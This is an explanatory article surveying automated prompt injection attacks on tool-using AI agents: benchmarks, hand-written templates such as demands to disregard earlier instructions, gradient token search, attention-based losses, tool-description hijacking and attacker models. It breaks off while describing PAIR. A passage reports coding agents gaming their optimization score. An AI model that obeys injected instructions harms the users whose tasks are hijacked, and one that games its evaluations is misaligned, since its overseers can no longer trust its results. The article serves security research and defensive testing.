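# Automated search for prompt injection attacks on tool-using AI agents

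## How agents are hijacked through what they read, and what an automated search does

An AI agent is a language model that works on a user's task by calling tools, such as a calendar search or an e-mail client, and reading what they return. Some of what it reads, such as e-mails from strangers, product reviews and web pages, was written by people other than the user. Anyone who writes such a text can put instructions in it, and the agent may carry them out as if the user had given them. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) treated it as a new kind of attack in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls it agent hijacking.

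Strong models are vulnerable too. In a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one success against every model. Human effort on that scale is too expensive for a developer to repeat for each new model. In an automated search, a program writes candidate texts, runs the agent on them, keeps the ones that came closest to hijacking it, and tries again.

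### The agent loop

In an example from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), a user asks an agent who else is coming to a networking event on 26 May. The software around the model starts a transcript with a system message, which sets the agent's role and describes the available tools, and adds the user's question. The model reads the transcript and writes a call to the calendar tool. The software runs the call and appends the calendar entry to the transcript. The model then reads the whole transcript again, including the new entry, and either calls another tool or answers. Most agents repeat some version of this cycle of reasoning, acting and observing, usually called ReAct, until the task is done.

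Suppose an outsider has written the event's description and included an instruction for the agent to e-mail a short greeting to an address the outsider chose. This planted text is the injection, and sending the e-mail is the injected goal. The user may never look at the description, but the agent reads it to answer the user's question.

A model can mistake such text for an order because, before each step, the software flattens the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. As Hofer and colleagues point out, only special markers show where the system message ends, where the user's turn begins and where a tool result starts. The same attention mechanism processes the user's question and the calendar entry. CAISI, in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), describes this as the latest form of an old security problem, in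 which a system that mixes trusted instructions with outside data lets whoever supplies the data supply instructions as well. Developers can train a model to treat what follows a tool marker as untrusted, but the model then has to apply that training correctly to every text it reads.

### How this differs from jailbreaking

Most of the algorithms for automated attack come from work on jailbreaking, and the two problems are easy to run together. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker. He or she controls the prompt and wants the model to produce something that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. In an indirect prompt injection the user is the victim. The attacker controls one field of one document, cannot touch the system message or the question, and depends on the agent to fetch the document unprompted. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker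 Moves Second*, put the difference in terms of whose intent the attack defeats: the model designer's in a jailbreak, the user's in an injection. (There is also direct prompt injection, in which someone types input that overrides the system message.)

The injected goal can be harmless in itself. E-mail assistants routinely send greetings, so the content of a request to send one gives the model no reason to refuse. The problem is that the request came from text the agent read rather than from the user.

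Success is also defined more narrowly for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. A jailbreak has mostly succeeded once the model starts to comply. In the calendar case, the agent has to call the e-mail tool with the right recipient, subject and body, and the attack fails if the agent agrees to everything but gets the address wrong. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) argue in *Learning to Inject* that this is why jailbreak optimizers work poorly for prompt injection. Those optimizers make the model more likely to begin its response by agreeing, which doesn't ensure that it makes the correct tool call.

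### What the attacker has to work with

Hofer and colleagues classify attackers along two axes, one of which is access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how changing each input token would shift the probability of a chosen output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Nasr and colleagues add a level in between, where the attacker can also see the probabilities the model gave to its possible outputs.

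The other axis is knowledge of the user's situation. A single-task attacker knows that the user will ask about the event on 26 May and what else is on the calendar, and can fit the injection to that. A task-universal attacker knows at most what kind of assistant the victim uses, and so needs a universal injection, which is one text, or one wrapper around any injected goal, that works across many tasks. The axes are independent, because someone who downloads an open model has all of its weights but may not know what a particular user will ask it.

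In both cases, Hofer and colleagues assume the attacker knows the tool descriptions, the prompt format and how the agent writes its tool calls. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows its design. Real attackers will often know less, so the results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of what would happen in practice.

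### The search as an optimization problem

Write $\mathbf{x}_{\text{fixed}}$ for everything in the transcript that the attacker cannot change and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}}$ for the attacker's own tokens. A function $C$ places the second inside the first, in this case in the event's description. Hofer and colleagues then state the attack on a single task as

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}}} P_{\theta}\big(\mathbf{y}^* \mid C(\mathbf{x}_{\text{fixed}}, \mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

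where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathbf{y}^*$ for the output the attacker wants, for instance the complete call to the e-mail tool. In words: of all the texts that could go into the description, find the one that makes the wanted output most probable. A language model writes one token at a time, so this probability is a product with one factor for each token of $\mathbf{y}^*$. A single improbable token is enough to sink it.

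For a universal injection the attacker collects $n$ cases, each with its own transcript and its own wanted output, and looks for one text that does well over all of them:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} P_{\theta}\big(\mathbf{y}^{*(i)} \mid C(\mathbf{x}_{\text{fixed}}^{(i)}, \mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

One injected text could work on both a calendar assistant and a banking assistant, even though their tools have different names and arguments. Hofer and colleagues explain that the transcript already contains the tool descriptions and the state of the environment, so the injection only has to steer the model into using them.

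The sum equals the expected number of cases in which the model writes the wanted output, regardless of how the chance of success is spread across them. An injection that always works on half of the cases and never on the rest gets the same total as one that works half of the time on every case. This matters later, when counting successes.

Nobody can solve either problem exactly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, thirty free positions allow $10^{150}$ different texts, and changing one word can shift the model's behavior a lot or not at all. A black-box attacker who sees only text cannot evaluate the formula and has to estimate from trial runs how good a candidate is. The wanted output is also a simplification, because an agent can usually reach the injected goal by more than one sequence of calls. So in practice the methods all work by trial and revision.

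### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe that procedure as a loop of four steps. Applied to the calendar event, it runs like this:

1. **Propose.** Write a batch of candidate texts for the event's description.
2. **Score.** Put each candidate into the calendar, run the agent on the user's question, and turn what happens into a number.
3. **Select.** Keep the candidates with the best numbers.
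4. **Update.** Change whatever will produce the next batch, and start again.

The families of methods differ mainly in the first step, proposing candidates, and the last, updating. A gradient method proposes single-token swaps and updates the text by making the best one. A search method has a language model rewrite candidates from a pool, then updates the pool. In reinforcement learning, an attacker model (a language model that writes injections) produces the candidates, and the update changes its weights to make texts like the successful ones more likely. Human testers also fit this scheme. In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants read the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, then reworded their attempts.

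Scoring is the hardest part of the search. The most direct score is binary, since the e-mail was either sent or not. Early in a search almost every candidate fails, so nearly all the scores are zero and the selection step cannot tell which candidates are better. Nasr and colleagues observe that a search with only this signal amounts to random search. Most methods therefore use a finer-grained score. With white-box access, or an interface that returns probabilities, this score can be the probability of the wanted output. In the search attack of Nasr and colleagues, a second language model grades each attempt from 1 to 10, while Chen and colleagues have a model judge whether a new candidate looks more promising than the best one so far.

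Each of these substitutes can mislead, because an optimizer sometimes raises its score in a way that has little to do with hijacking the agent. Nasr and colleagues saw this in one of their experiments, where the attacker model learned to repeat a string until the target echoed it. They checked all their reported attacks by hand to rule out such successes.

The score also depends on what the attacker can observe. An attacker who tells the agent to send them an e-mail knows the attack worked when the e-mail arrives. But Chen and colleagues regard it as a strong assumption that an attacker can read the full output of somebody else's agent after each attempt. The assumption is reasonable for a developer testing its own product, or for an attacker who has built a copy of the victim's set-up to practice on.

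Each score requires at least one run of the target. The number of runs a search may use is its query budget, and budgets vary enormously. Chen and colleagues allow 260 evaluations for each pair of user task and injected goal. By Nasr and colleagues' count, the best-known gradient attack, in its original jailbreaking form, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) for a string of 20 tokens. If a comparison of two methods ignores their budgets, one can easily look better only because it was allowed more queries.

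### Two test environments

To run the loop, a researcher needs an agent, tools, user tasks and a way to check what happened. Most results in this field come from two public benchmarks.

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions do direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, and 32 steal private data. Each test starts partway through the agent loop, on the assumption that the agent has already made the correct tool call for the user. The agent is given a tool result containing the injection, and a direct-harm attack succeeds if the agent then calls the attacker's tool. For data theft, GPT-4 makes up a plausible result for the first malicious call, and the agent must then also send the data to the attacker. Because the benchmark essentially tests a single decision,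 it takes little compute to run and is rather favorable to attackers.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a setting closer to real office work. The agent operates in one of four domains (Workspace, with e-mail, calendar and files; Slack; Travel; Banking) and must work out for itself how to complete the task, which can take up to 18 tool calls. Placeholders mark the places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an e-mail. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injected goals. Pairing each task with each goal in the same domain gave 629 cases, and a later version has 949.

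To determine whether an attack succeeded, AgentDojo runs a short piece of code that checks the state of the environment after the run, such as whether the outbox contains a message to the attacker's address. Having a language model judge the outcome would scale better, but Debenedetti and colleagues rejected this option because an injection that can hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the benchmark. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train attacker models separately for InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Against OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, a single attempt succeeded 95% of the time on InjecAgent and 24% on AgentDojo. Because the training was separate, the gap is not purely due to difficulty. Still, a success rate on InjecAgent is fairly weak evidence of how vulnerable an agent would be when it has to complete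 a whole task.

### Hand-written templates as the baseline

Both benchmarks come with ready-made attacks: fixed wordings, written by people, into which the tester inserts the injected goal. They are what automated methods have to beat. Chen and colleagues ran six of them on the 949 cases of AgentDojo, with these success rates:

| Type of template | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
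| The bare request | 0.5% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| A demand to disregard earlier instructions | 1.6% | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| InjecAgent's wording, a more emphatic version of that demand | 2.4% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| An imitation of a system message | 1.4% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| A message that names the tools to call | 15.5% | 20.5% | 0.6% |
| An "important message" that puts the goal before the user's task | 23.6% | 20.2% | 1.2% |

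Wording affects success considerably on the first two models but hardly at all on the third, where the differences amount to only a few cases. A template can even lower the success rate. When Zhan and colleagues added the emphatic wording to the bare request on InjecAgent, success rose from 23.6% to 47.0% against a GPT-4 agent but fell from 11.4% to 3.4% against Claude 2.

Small changes in an injection's wording also affect how often it succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues varied how the "important message" template addressed the model and the user. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 45.8% of cases with generic forms of address and 47.7% with both correct names, but in only about 23% when either the user's or the model's name was wrong. An attacker who is unsure of the names therefore does better to leave them out.

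Resistance to template attacks is weak evidence that an agent is safe, since the templates are public and developers have had time to train against them. CAISI tested this on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against which the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that particular model, using some of the Workspace tasks and holding back the rest. On the tasks held back, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. An automated method is useful if it can find comparable attacks without human testers.

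### Counting successes

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the injected goal. Studies differ in which attempts they count. Zhan and colleagues, for instance, exclude runs in which the agent's output made no sense, because such output doesn't show whether the agent resisted the attack.

Two further measures track how well the agent serves the user. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, and utility under attack is the share it completes with an injection present. If the agent sends the attacker's e-mail but also tells the user who is coming to the networking event, the user has little reason to suspect anything. Templates tend to disrupt the user's tasks. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the "important message" template cut the share of user tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash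 completed from 48% to 27%. Utility under attack also captures sabotage, where the injection stops the agent from doing its job but achieves nothing else for the attacker.

An average success rate across injected goals doesn't show how much the goals differ in consequence. CAISI tested five goals on the same Claude model, ranging from sending an innocuous e-mail to running a malicious script, and the average success rate was 57%. The script was among the goals with a high success rate, which is much more serious than the same rate would be for the e-mail.

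ASR describes one attempt, but an attacker can often make several. Papers therefore also report success within $k$ attempts (ASR@k or Success@N), the share of cases in which at least one of $k$ attempts works. Papers define an attempt differently, so these figures should not be compared directly. CAISI ran each attack 25 times and relied on the agent's randomness to vary the outcome, which raised the average over those five goals from 57% to 80%. Yin and colleagues draw ten texts from their attacker model for each case. Hofer and colleagues repeat the entire search four times and evaluate each resulting injection six times.

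Nor can one work out success within $k$ attempts from the ASR. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeds against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo in 24% of single attempts. If every case offered the same odds and the ten attempts were independent, the share of cases with at least one success would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.24)^{10} \approx 0.94$$

They measured 38%. The reason is that the odds are very unequal. Let $p_i$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds on case $i$. Over $N$ cases the two measures are

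$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{success within } k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\big]$$

Extra attempts help most where $p_i$ is small but above zero. They don't help where $p_i$ is zero, and barely help where it is already near one. If every case were at one of these extremes, success within ten attempts would equal the ASR of 24%. The measured 38% is much closer to this than to the 94% expected if every case had equal odds. All ten attempts failed in 62% of the cases, and about 63% of attempts succeeded in the remaining 38% (0.24 divided by 0.38). CAISI's figures show the same pattern. If every case had a 57% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, but the measured figure was 80%.

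Such a concentration has two possible explanations. Some cases may be hard to attack however the injection is worded. AgentDojo has at least one such goal, which requires the agent to book an expensive hotel and e-mail out the user's personal details. Debenedetti and colleagues never got GPT-4o to do both. Alternatively, the attacker model may be writing nearly the same text in all ten attempts, so that they succeed or fail together on a given case. The two measures are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but testing a better attacker can help. When Yin and colleagues retrained their attacker with tasks from a second benchmark added, its success rate on GPT-5-nano rose to 52% for a single attempt and 75% within ten attempts. More than half of the cases that had withstood all ten of the earlier attacker's attempts must therefore have been vulnerable.

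## Searching over tokens, with and without gradients

The most direct way to search for an injection is to treat it as a sequence of tokens and change them one at a time. The result need not make sense to a person, because it is judged only by its effect on the target's output. The standard algorithm is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a jailbreaking method. Most later token searches modify it.

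### How Greedy Coordinate Gradient works

GCG needs white-box access. The attacker fixes a target output, meaning the text that the model should write, and marks the positions in the input that the search may change. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, set out the algorithm for prompt injection. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the whole input and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ for the tokens of the target output. The loss is

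$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P_{\theta}\big(y_j \mid \mathbf{x}, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}\big)$$

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the attacker wants to maximize, so a lower loss means a more probable target output.

A gradient measures the effect of small changes, and a token cannot change by a small amount. GCG gets around this by writing the token at position $i$ as a one-hot vector: a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the token actually present has a 1 and all the others have a 0. The model's first layer converts this list into the numbers it computes with, and everything after that is differentiable. One backward pass through the model therefore gives a slope $g_{i,v}$ for every position $i$ and every vocabulary token $v$. Replacing the current token $u$ with $v$ takes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so a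 straight-line estimate of the effect on the loss is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_{i,v} - g_{i,u}$$

With 20 free positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, one pass yields two million of these estimates. A single step of the search then looks like this, using the settings of Pandya and colleagues:

1. For each of the 20 positions, list the 256 tokens with the most promising slopes. That leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
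2. Draw 512 of these swaps. Each one gives a candidate text that differs from the current text in a single token.
3. Run the model on all 512 candidates and compute the actual loss of each.
4. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new current text.

The search repeats this 500 times. It is called "greedy" because it takes the best candidate at each step, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. The best candidate can still be worse than the text it replaces, so the program returns the best text from the whole run rather than the last one.

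Gradients are a doubtful guide to the effect of swapping a token. As Pandya and colleagues explain, a gradient describes the loss near the current text, while a swap moves to a distant point. The estimate is good if the loss changes smoothly between the two points and may be worthless if it doesn't.

### Adapting it to agents

Hofer and colleagues had a language model turn each injected goal into a sentence of agreement, which they used as the target output. In the calendar example, the agent announces that it will send the greeting to the attacker's address. They decided against using the exact tool call, the natural target for an agent, because a call written in JSON takes many tokens and breaks if any of them is wrong.

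They also put free tokens on both sides of the injected goal, which stays fixed and readable. On the Workspace tasks, 15 tokens before the goal and 15 after it gave an ASR of about 14%, compared with 8% when all 30 came before the goal and 3% when all 30 came after it.

The search optimizes a sequence of tokens, but an attacker can only plant text. When the agent's software converts that text back into tokens, it may split the text in different places, and the model then reads a different sequence from the one the search optimized. To avoid this, Hofer and colleagues convert every candidate into text and back and discard it if the tokens have changed. They also allow only printable ASCII characters, so that the injection survives the data formats that tools use.

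Each run took 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or about 205,000 evaluations. The test set had 80 pairs of a user task and an injected goal, 20 from each of AgentDojo's four domains. For universal injections, the search minimized the average loss over 18 training pairs from three domains.

Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the single-task injections had an ASR of 23.0% and the universal ones 24.1%. The request alone, without optimized tokens, succeeded about 25% of the time on Slack, 20% on Banking, and almost never on Workspace or Travel. The average was roughly 11%, so GCG about doubled the success rate. Tree search with an attacker model, the subject of the next section, reached about 45% without using the weights. Gemma3-4B was more resistant than Qwen3-4B, but it also completed fewer of the user's tasks, so its resistance may partly come from an inability to follow complicated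 instructions.

A single-task run took about 1.5 hours on an H200 GPU and a universal run about 21.9 hours, because the universal search works through all 18 training pairs. An attacker with many cases to cover would still use less GPU time with the universal run, which takes only as long as about fifteen single-task runs. Hofer and colleagues suggest that optimizing over varied tasks helps the search escape local optima, which are texts that no single swap improves, but a difference of one percentage point is weak evidence for this.

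The successful strings mostly look like noise. Some contain fragments related to agreeing or to the tool, which the search apparently found without being set up to produce sensible text.

### What the gradient contributes

To test whether the gradient helps, two groups replaced the shortlist in step 1 with randomly chosen tokens and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

Pandya and colleagues ran the gradient and random versions on 50 ordinary instructions with accompanying data. In the injection, 20 free tokens followed a request to print one fixed word. Both versions started from the same random text and had the same number of steps and candidates. For each instruction, the researchers subtracted the random version's lowest loss from the gradient version's. The mean difference stayed near zero, between −0.2 and 0.7 depending on how many runs they averaged. Single runs differed a lot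 in both directions (the standard deviation across instructions was as high as 8.4), but averaging removed much of this variation, and the starting text and chance affected the results more than the gradient did.

Hofer and colleagues got a similar result on agents. On the Slack and Workspace tasks with Qwen3-4B, random proposals succeeded in about 33% of attempts and gradient proposals in about 25%. Over four runs, the random version hijacked the agent at least once in 67% of cases, compared with 50% for the gradient version. They cite a parallel finding in jailbreaking, where RAILS, a gradient-free local search, matched gradient-based methods.

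The random version still computes the exact loss of every candidate, which requires the probability of each token in the target output, so it is not a black-box attack. The ablation removes only the use of the gradient to choose which swaps to test. Picking the best of several hundred measured candidates is already effective, and the gradient seems to add little.

Both groups suspect that the shape of the loss surface is the cause. If the loss changes erratically from one token to the next, the gradient doesn't predict the effect of a swap, and a random shortlist is as good as any other.

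### Agreement without action

The result on agents, at least, has a competing explanation. Chen and colleagues object that jailbreak optimizers make a model agree without making it produce the right tool call, and this objection applies when the target output is a sentence of agreement. If the gradient helps the search reach a lower loss, but the lower loss mostly produces more agreement and few extra tool calls, the two versions would have similar success rates even on a smooth surface.

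An agent can agree to an injected task without completing it. In their tree-search experiments, Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade each attempt from the agent's first response, including what the agent said it would do. Of the attempts on Qwen3-4B that this judge counted as successes, only 52.3% passed AgentDojo's check of what had happened. The figure doesn't measure how often a GCG injection wins agreement without action, because these were not GCG attacks and the judge was instructed to reward partial progress. It does show that stated intent is a poor proxy for a completed action on this model.

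Optimizing for the exact tool call would remove the mismatch, but it lowered ASR when Hofer and colleagues tried it on a reduced set of tasks. ASR was about 5% with the exact call as the target output and about 13% with the sentence of agreement. The exact call succeeded at least once in four runs on nearly as many cases (30% versus 35%), but much less reliably. The mismatch makes the attack less effective, but this evidence suggests that the difficulty of forcing a long, rigid string reduces its success more.

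The experiment by Pandya and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. Their attack succeeded if the model printed the target word, so the loss matched the criterion for success. The gradient still gave no advantage, even when they compared losses directly. This favors the rugged surface as the reason for the tie. The mismatch may better explain why neither version has much success against agents. The inference is tentative, since printing a word in response to one prompt is a much simpler task than operating tools.

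### Optimizing on a few cases, attacking many

Before anyone adapted GCG to tool-using agents, two 2024 papers used gradient search to find reusable injections. NeuralExec, by Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, learns a "trigger" consisting of a prefix and a suffix placed around the attacker's instruction, an arrangement Hofer and colleagues later adopted. Liu and colleagues pursued a similar aim in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*. Both methods optimize tokens on training cases and then apply them to new ones.

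Pan, Liu and Xiao (2025), in *OET*, built a toolkit that makes it easier to test how well a string trained on a few examples works on hundreds of others. The toolkit converts question-answering data into a common format, trains adversarial strings with whichever optimizer the user supplies, inserts them into test questions, and checks the outputs for a target phrase. Pan and colleagues ran seven optimizers against SecAlign, a model whose developers had fine-tuned it to ignore instructions in data. They used eight datasets, most with five training examples and 400 test examples.

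GCG succeeded on 16% to 59% of the test examples, depending on the dataset. An older gradient method, universal adversarial triggers, ranged from 5% to 78% and averaged slightly higher (43%, compared with 37% for GCG). The other five optimizers stayed at 6% or below, apart from a single result of 19%.

Those five methods could find strings that worked on the training examples, but the strings generalized poorly. PEZ, which also uses gradients, reached 100% on the training examples of two datasets and 0% on the corresponding test sets. On another dataset, PAIR, in which a language model writes the text, fell from 93% on the training examples to 0% on the test set. GCG and the triggers generalize better, but their results vary so much across datasets that a ranking based on one or two of them would mean little.

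The success rates are probably too high. Pan and colleagues attack each example five times and count the attack as successful if the phrase appears anywhere in a response, so a model that quoted the injected instruction while refusing to follow it would count as hijacked. Their datasets also don't involve tools.

### Using the model's internals as the score

When the probability of the target output is a poor guide for the search, an attacker with access to the model's weights can use a different one. ASTRA, an attack by Pandya and colleagues, uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. A typical model has more than a thousand attention heads, and each head's attention weights over the input add up to 1. If the attacker's instruction were the only text in the input, the model would follow it. ASTRA searches for tokens that bring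 the model close to that condition by drawing attention away from all other text.

Let $J$ be the positions of the attacker's instruction and $A_h[n,j]$ the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$ when the model is about to write its first output token. The loss for that token is

$$\text{AttLoss} = \sum_{h} w_h \Big(1 - \sum_{j \in J} A_h[n,j]\Big)$$

The loss reaches zero when every head with nonzero weight puts all its attention on the instruction. For a longer target output, the loss is the sum of the losses for its tokens. The weight $w_h$ reflects how strongly a small change in head $h$'s attention would affect the probability of the target word. Pandya and colleagues estimate it from gradients on a separate set of inputs, and set it to zero for the many heads with little effect. Using gradients means they don't have to switch heads off one by one to find which ones matter. ASTRA first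 minimizes this loss with GCG's own procedure, then runs ordinary GCG from the resulting text.

They tested the attack on models defended by SecAlign, whose developers had reported almost complete resistance to GCG. The results for the Llama-3 version, on 40 examples, depend heavily on how many tokens the attacker may use:

| Free tokens before and after the instruction | GCG | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|
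| 0 and 20 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 5 and 20 | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| 10 and 20 | 35% | 60% |
| 15 and 20 | 45% | 72.5% |

ASTRA does better in every row, by a margin too large and consistent to dismiss even with so few examples. But putting the first five tokens before the instruction helps plain GCG about as much as switching to the new loss does once those five tokens are in place. This fits the finding by Hofer and colleagues that free tokens work best on both sides of the instruction. SecAlign's developers had tested it with 20 tokens, all after the instruction, so part of its apparent strength came from the restricted form of the attack. As with the toolkit of Pan and colleagues, the goal was only to make the model print a word, and the attacker knew the entire prompt.

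Another approach uses no gradients during the search and scores prompts using a second, freely available model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to direct injection in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*. They assembled 20,000 attack prompts from texts people had written for an online game and ran them on Qwen2.5-7B. For each prompt, they recorded the model's activations (the intermediate values inside the network) and whether the attack worked. They then trained a small classifier on this data and converted its outputs into an "energy" score, where lower values are meant to indicate better attacks.

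The search starts from one of the human-written prompts, picks a position at random, and has BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, suggest a replacement word. Let $X$ be the old text, $X'$ the new one and $i$ the changed position. The program accepts the change with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{e^{-E(X')}\; p_{\text{BERT}}(X_i \mid \text{rest})}{e^{-E(X)}\; p_{\text{BERT}}(X'_i \mid \text{rest})}\right)$$

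A change that lowers the energy $E$ is more likely to survive, but the program sometimes accepts one that raises it, which lets the search escape local optima. The two BERT terms correct for BERT's tendency to suggest common words. This procedure is a standard form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling. It does not use the target until the text is finished.

Averaged over five models, the optimized prompts succeeded 49.6% of the time, against 18.4% for GCG strings and 37.0% for a set of expert-written prompts. But the human-written prompts that the search started from already succeeded 44.6% of the time, so the search added only five points. Most of that gain comes from Qwen2.5-7B, the model that supplied the activations, where success rose from 58.0% to 71.6%. On the other four models the average gain was 2.8 points, with none on GPT-4o-mini. The search looks more useful on two tasks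 that the classifier had never seen, where the average success rate rose from 20.7% to 36.6%.

The score is also puzzling because nothing in it directly favors success. The energy formula adds up the classifier's outputs for successful and failed attacks, so it measures how typical a prompt is of the whole collection. Li and colleagues defend it empirically. When they grouped starting prompts by success rate, average energy fell almost linearly as success rose (a correlation of −0.979). Correlations between group averages tend to be much stronger than those between individual prompts, so the energy may be a less reliable guide to any single swap than it is to these averages.

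### Injections in tool descriptions

An attacker can also plant text in a tool's description. An agent with thousands of tools can't read every description for each task. Instead, a retriever picks the handful whose descriptions best match the user's request, and the language model chooses among those. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan et al., 2025) describes an attacker who publishes a tool on an open platform and wants agents to choose it for a certain kind of task, such as weather queries.

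The ToolHijacker attack splits the description of the attacker's tool into two parts, one to get the tool retrieved and the other to make the language model select it. In this scenario, the attacker cannot see or query the real agent, so the search runs on a stand-in with its own retriever, language model, sample requests and competing tools.

Shi and colleagues wrote two optimizers for each part:

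- **Without gradients.** A language model writes the retrieval part by summarizing what a tool would need to do to answer the sample requests. For the selection part, an attacker model produces variants in a tree, and the program keeps those that win over the stand-in on the most sample requests.
- **With gradients.** Token swaps raise the similarity between the retrieval part and the sample requests. For the selection part, the loss combines the probability of the full answer that selects the tool, the probability of the tool's name alone, and a term that keeps the text readable.

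Both parts are necessary. In a test of the gradient-free version on GPT-4o, the retrieval part alone got the tool onto the shortlist every time, but the model chose it in only 5% of cases. With the selection part alone, the tool reached the shortlist in 65% of cases and the model chose it in 63%. With both parts, the model chose it in 99%.

Across eight target models from 2023 and 2024, the gradient-free optimizer averaged a 94% attack success rate on a benchmark with 199 legitimate tools and 84% on one with 9,650. The gradient-based optimizer averaged 94% and 89%. Five hand-written attacks never exceeded 33% on GPT-4o, largely because the retriever rarely selected them.

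These averages don't settle whether gradients help, because the gradient-free version used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as its stand-in, while the gradient-based version used an 8-billion-parameter one. They do show that token optimization can work very well against part of an agent. The task is probably easier than hijacking a calendar assistant, for two reasons. First, the attack succeeds as soon as the model writes a short target output, so the model can't agree to the attack and then fail to carry it out. Second, tool descriptions are supposed to influence which tool the model picks, so the attacker doesn't have to pull the agent away from the user's request. However, success here means only that the agent selected the tool, and any harm depends on what the tool does next.

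### Having an AI agent write the search algorithm

Researchers have designed more than 30 successors to GCG by hand. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers from the MATS program, Imperial College London and institutes in Tübingen instead used AI coding agents to design such methods. The agents write the program that searches for injections, not the injections themselves.

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had the code and results of 33 existing methods and a script that tests a new method with a fixed amount of compute. In each round it read the earlier results, wrote a new variant and submitted it for testing. The training task was to find 15 tokens that make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens, with no other text in the input. The targets were deliberately random so that they had no meaning to exploit and a method could do well only by being good at optimization.

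After 100 rounds on three small open models, the best algorithm reached a loss of 0.26 on new random targets for Qwen2.5-7B. The strongest existing method, an improved version of GCG, reached 4.02 with its original settings and 2.45 after conventional automatic tuning. The researchers then used the new algorithm for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model that was trained to resist injections and had not been used in those 100 rounds. The goal was again to make the model output one word. The algorithm succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method.

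This result changes how to interpret the tests with random tokens. The winning algorithm uses gradients to adjust weighted mixtures of tokens, gradually narrowing each mixture to a single token, whereas GCG picks one swap at a time. The winning algorithm's success suggests that gradients contain useful information about these losses and that single-token swaps are a poor way to extract it. The loss surface may also be rougher when the input contains a long transcript than when it contains only the attacker's 15 tokens.

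In *Claudini*, the agent made most of its progress by combining published methods and adjusting their settings. Its few new ideas were mainly ways to restart progress when a search got stuck. An agent that started with only GCG and an internet connection reached a loss no lower than 2.12 on the training targets, compared with 0.12 with the full library. The agents also exploited the score. One built on GPT-5.5 started its search from a copy of the ten target tokens, which fit within the 15 free tokens. This lowered the loss without improving the optimizer. The researchers excluded that variant, and it did worse against Meta-SecAlign-70B than the best of the tuned earlier methods.

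Because tuning has such a large effect, comparisons between families of attacks can be misleading. Hofer and colleagues found that tree search was about twice as successful as GCG on agents, but they ran a fairly standard GCG, so some of that gap may reflect the age of the algorithm. However, the injection test in *Claudini* required a single word of output, and an optimizer that forces one word every time may still struggle to get an agent to make a correct tool call.

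## Attacker language models that write and revise injections

An attacker model can reword its failed attempts, as human testers do. It needs no training and no access to the target's weights. Its instructions describe the injected goal, and its only information about the target comes from the record of earlier attempts in its prompt.

### Revision in a single conversation

The simplest version comes from jailbreaking. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which an attacker $A$ writes a prompt, the target $T$ responds, and a judge decides whether the response contains the forbidden content. If $C_t$ is the attacker's conversation after round $t$, one round is

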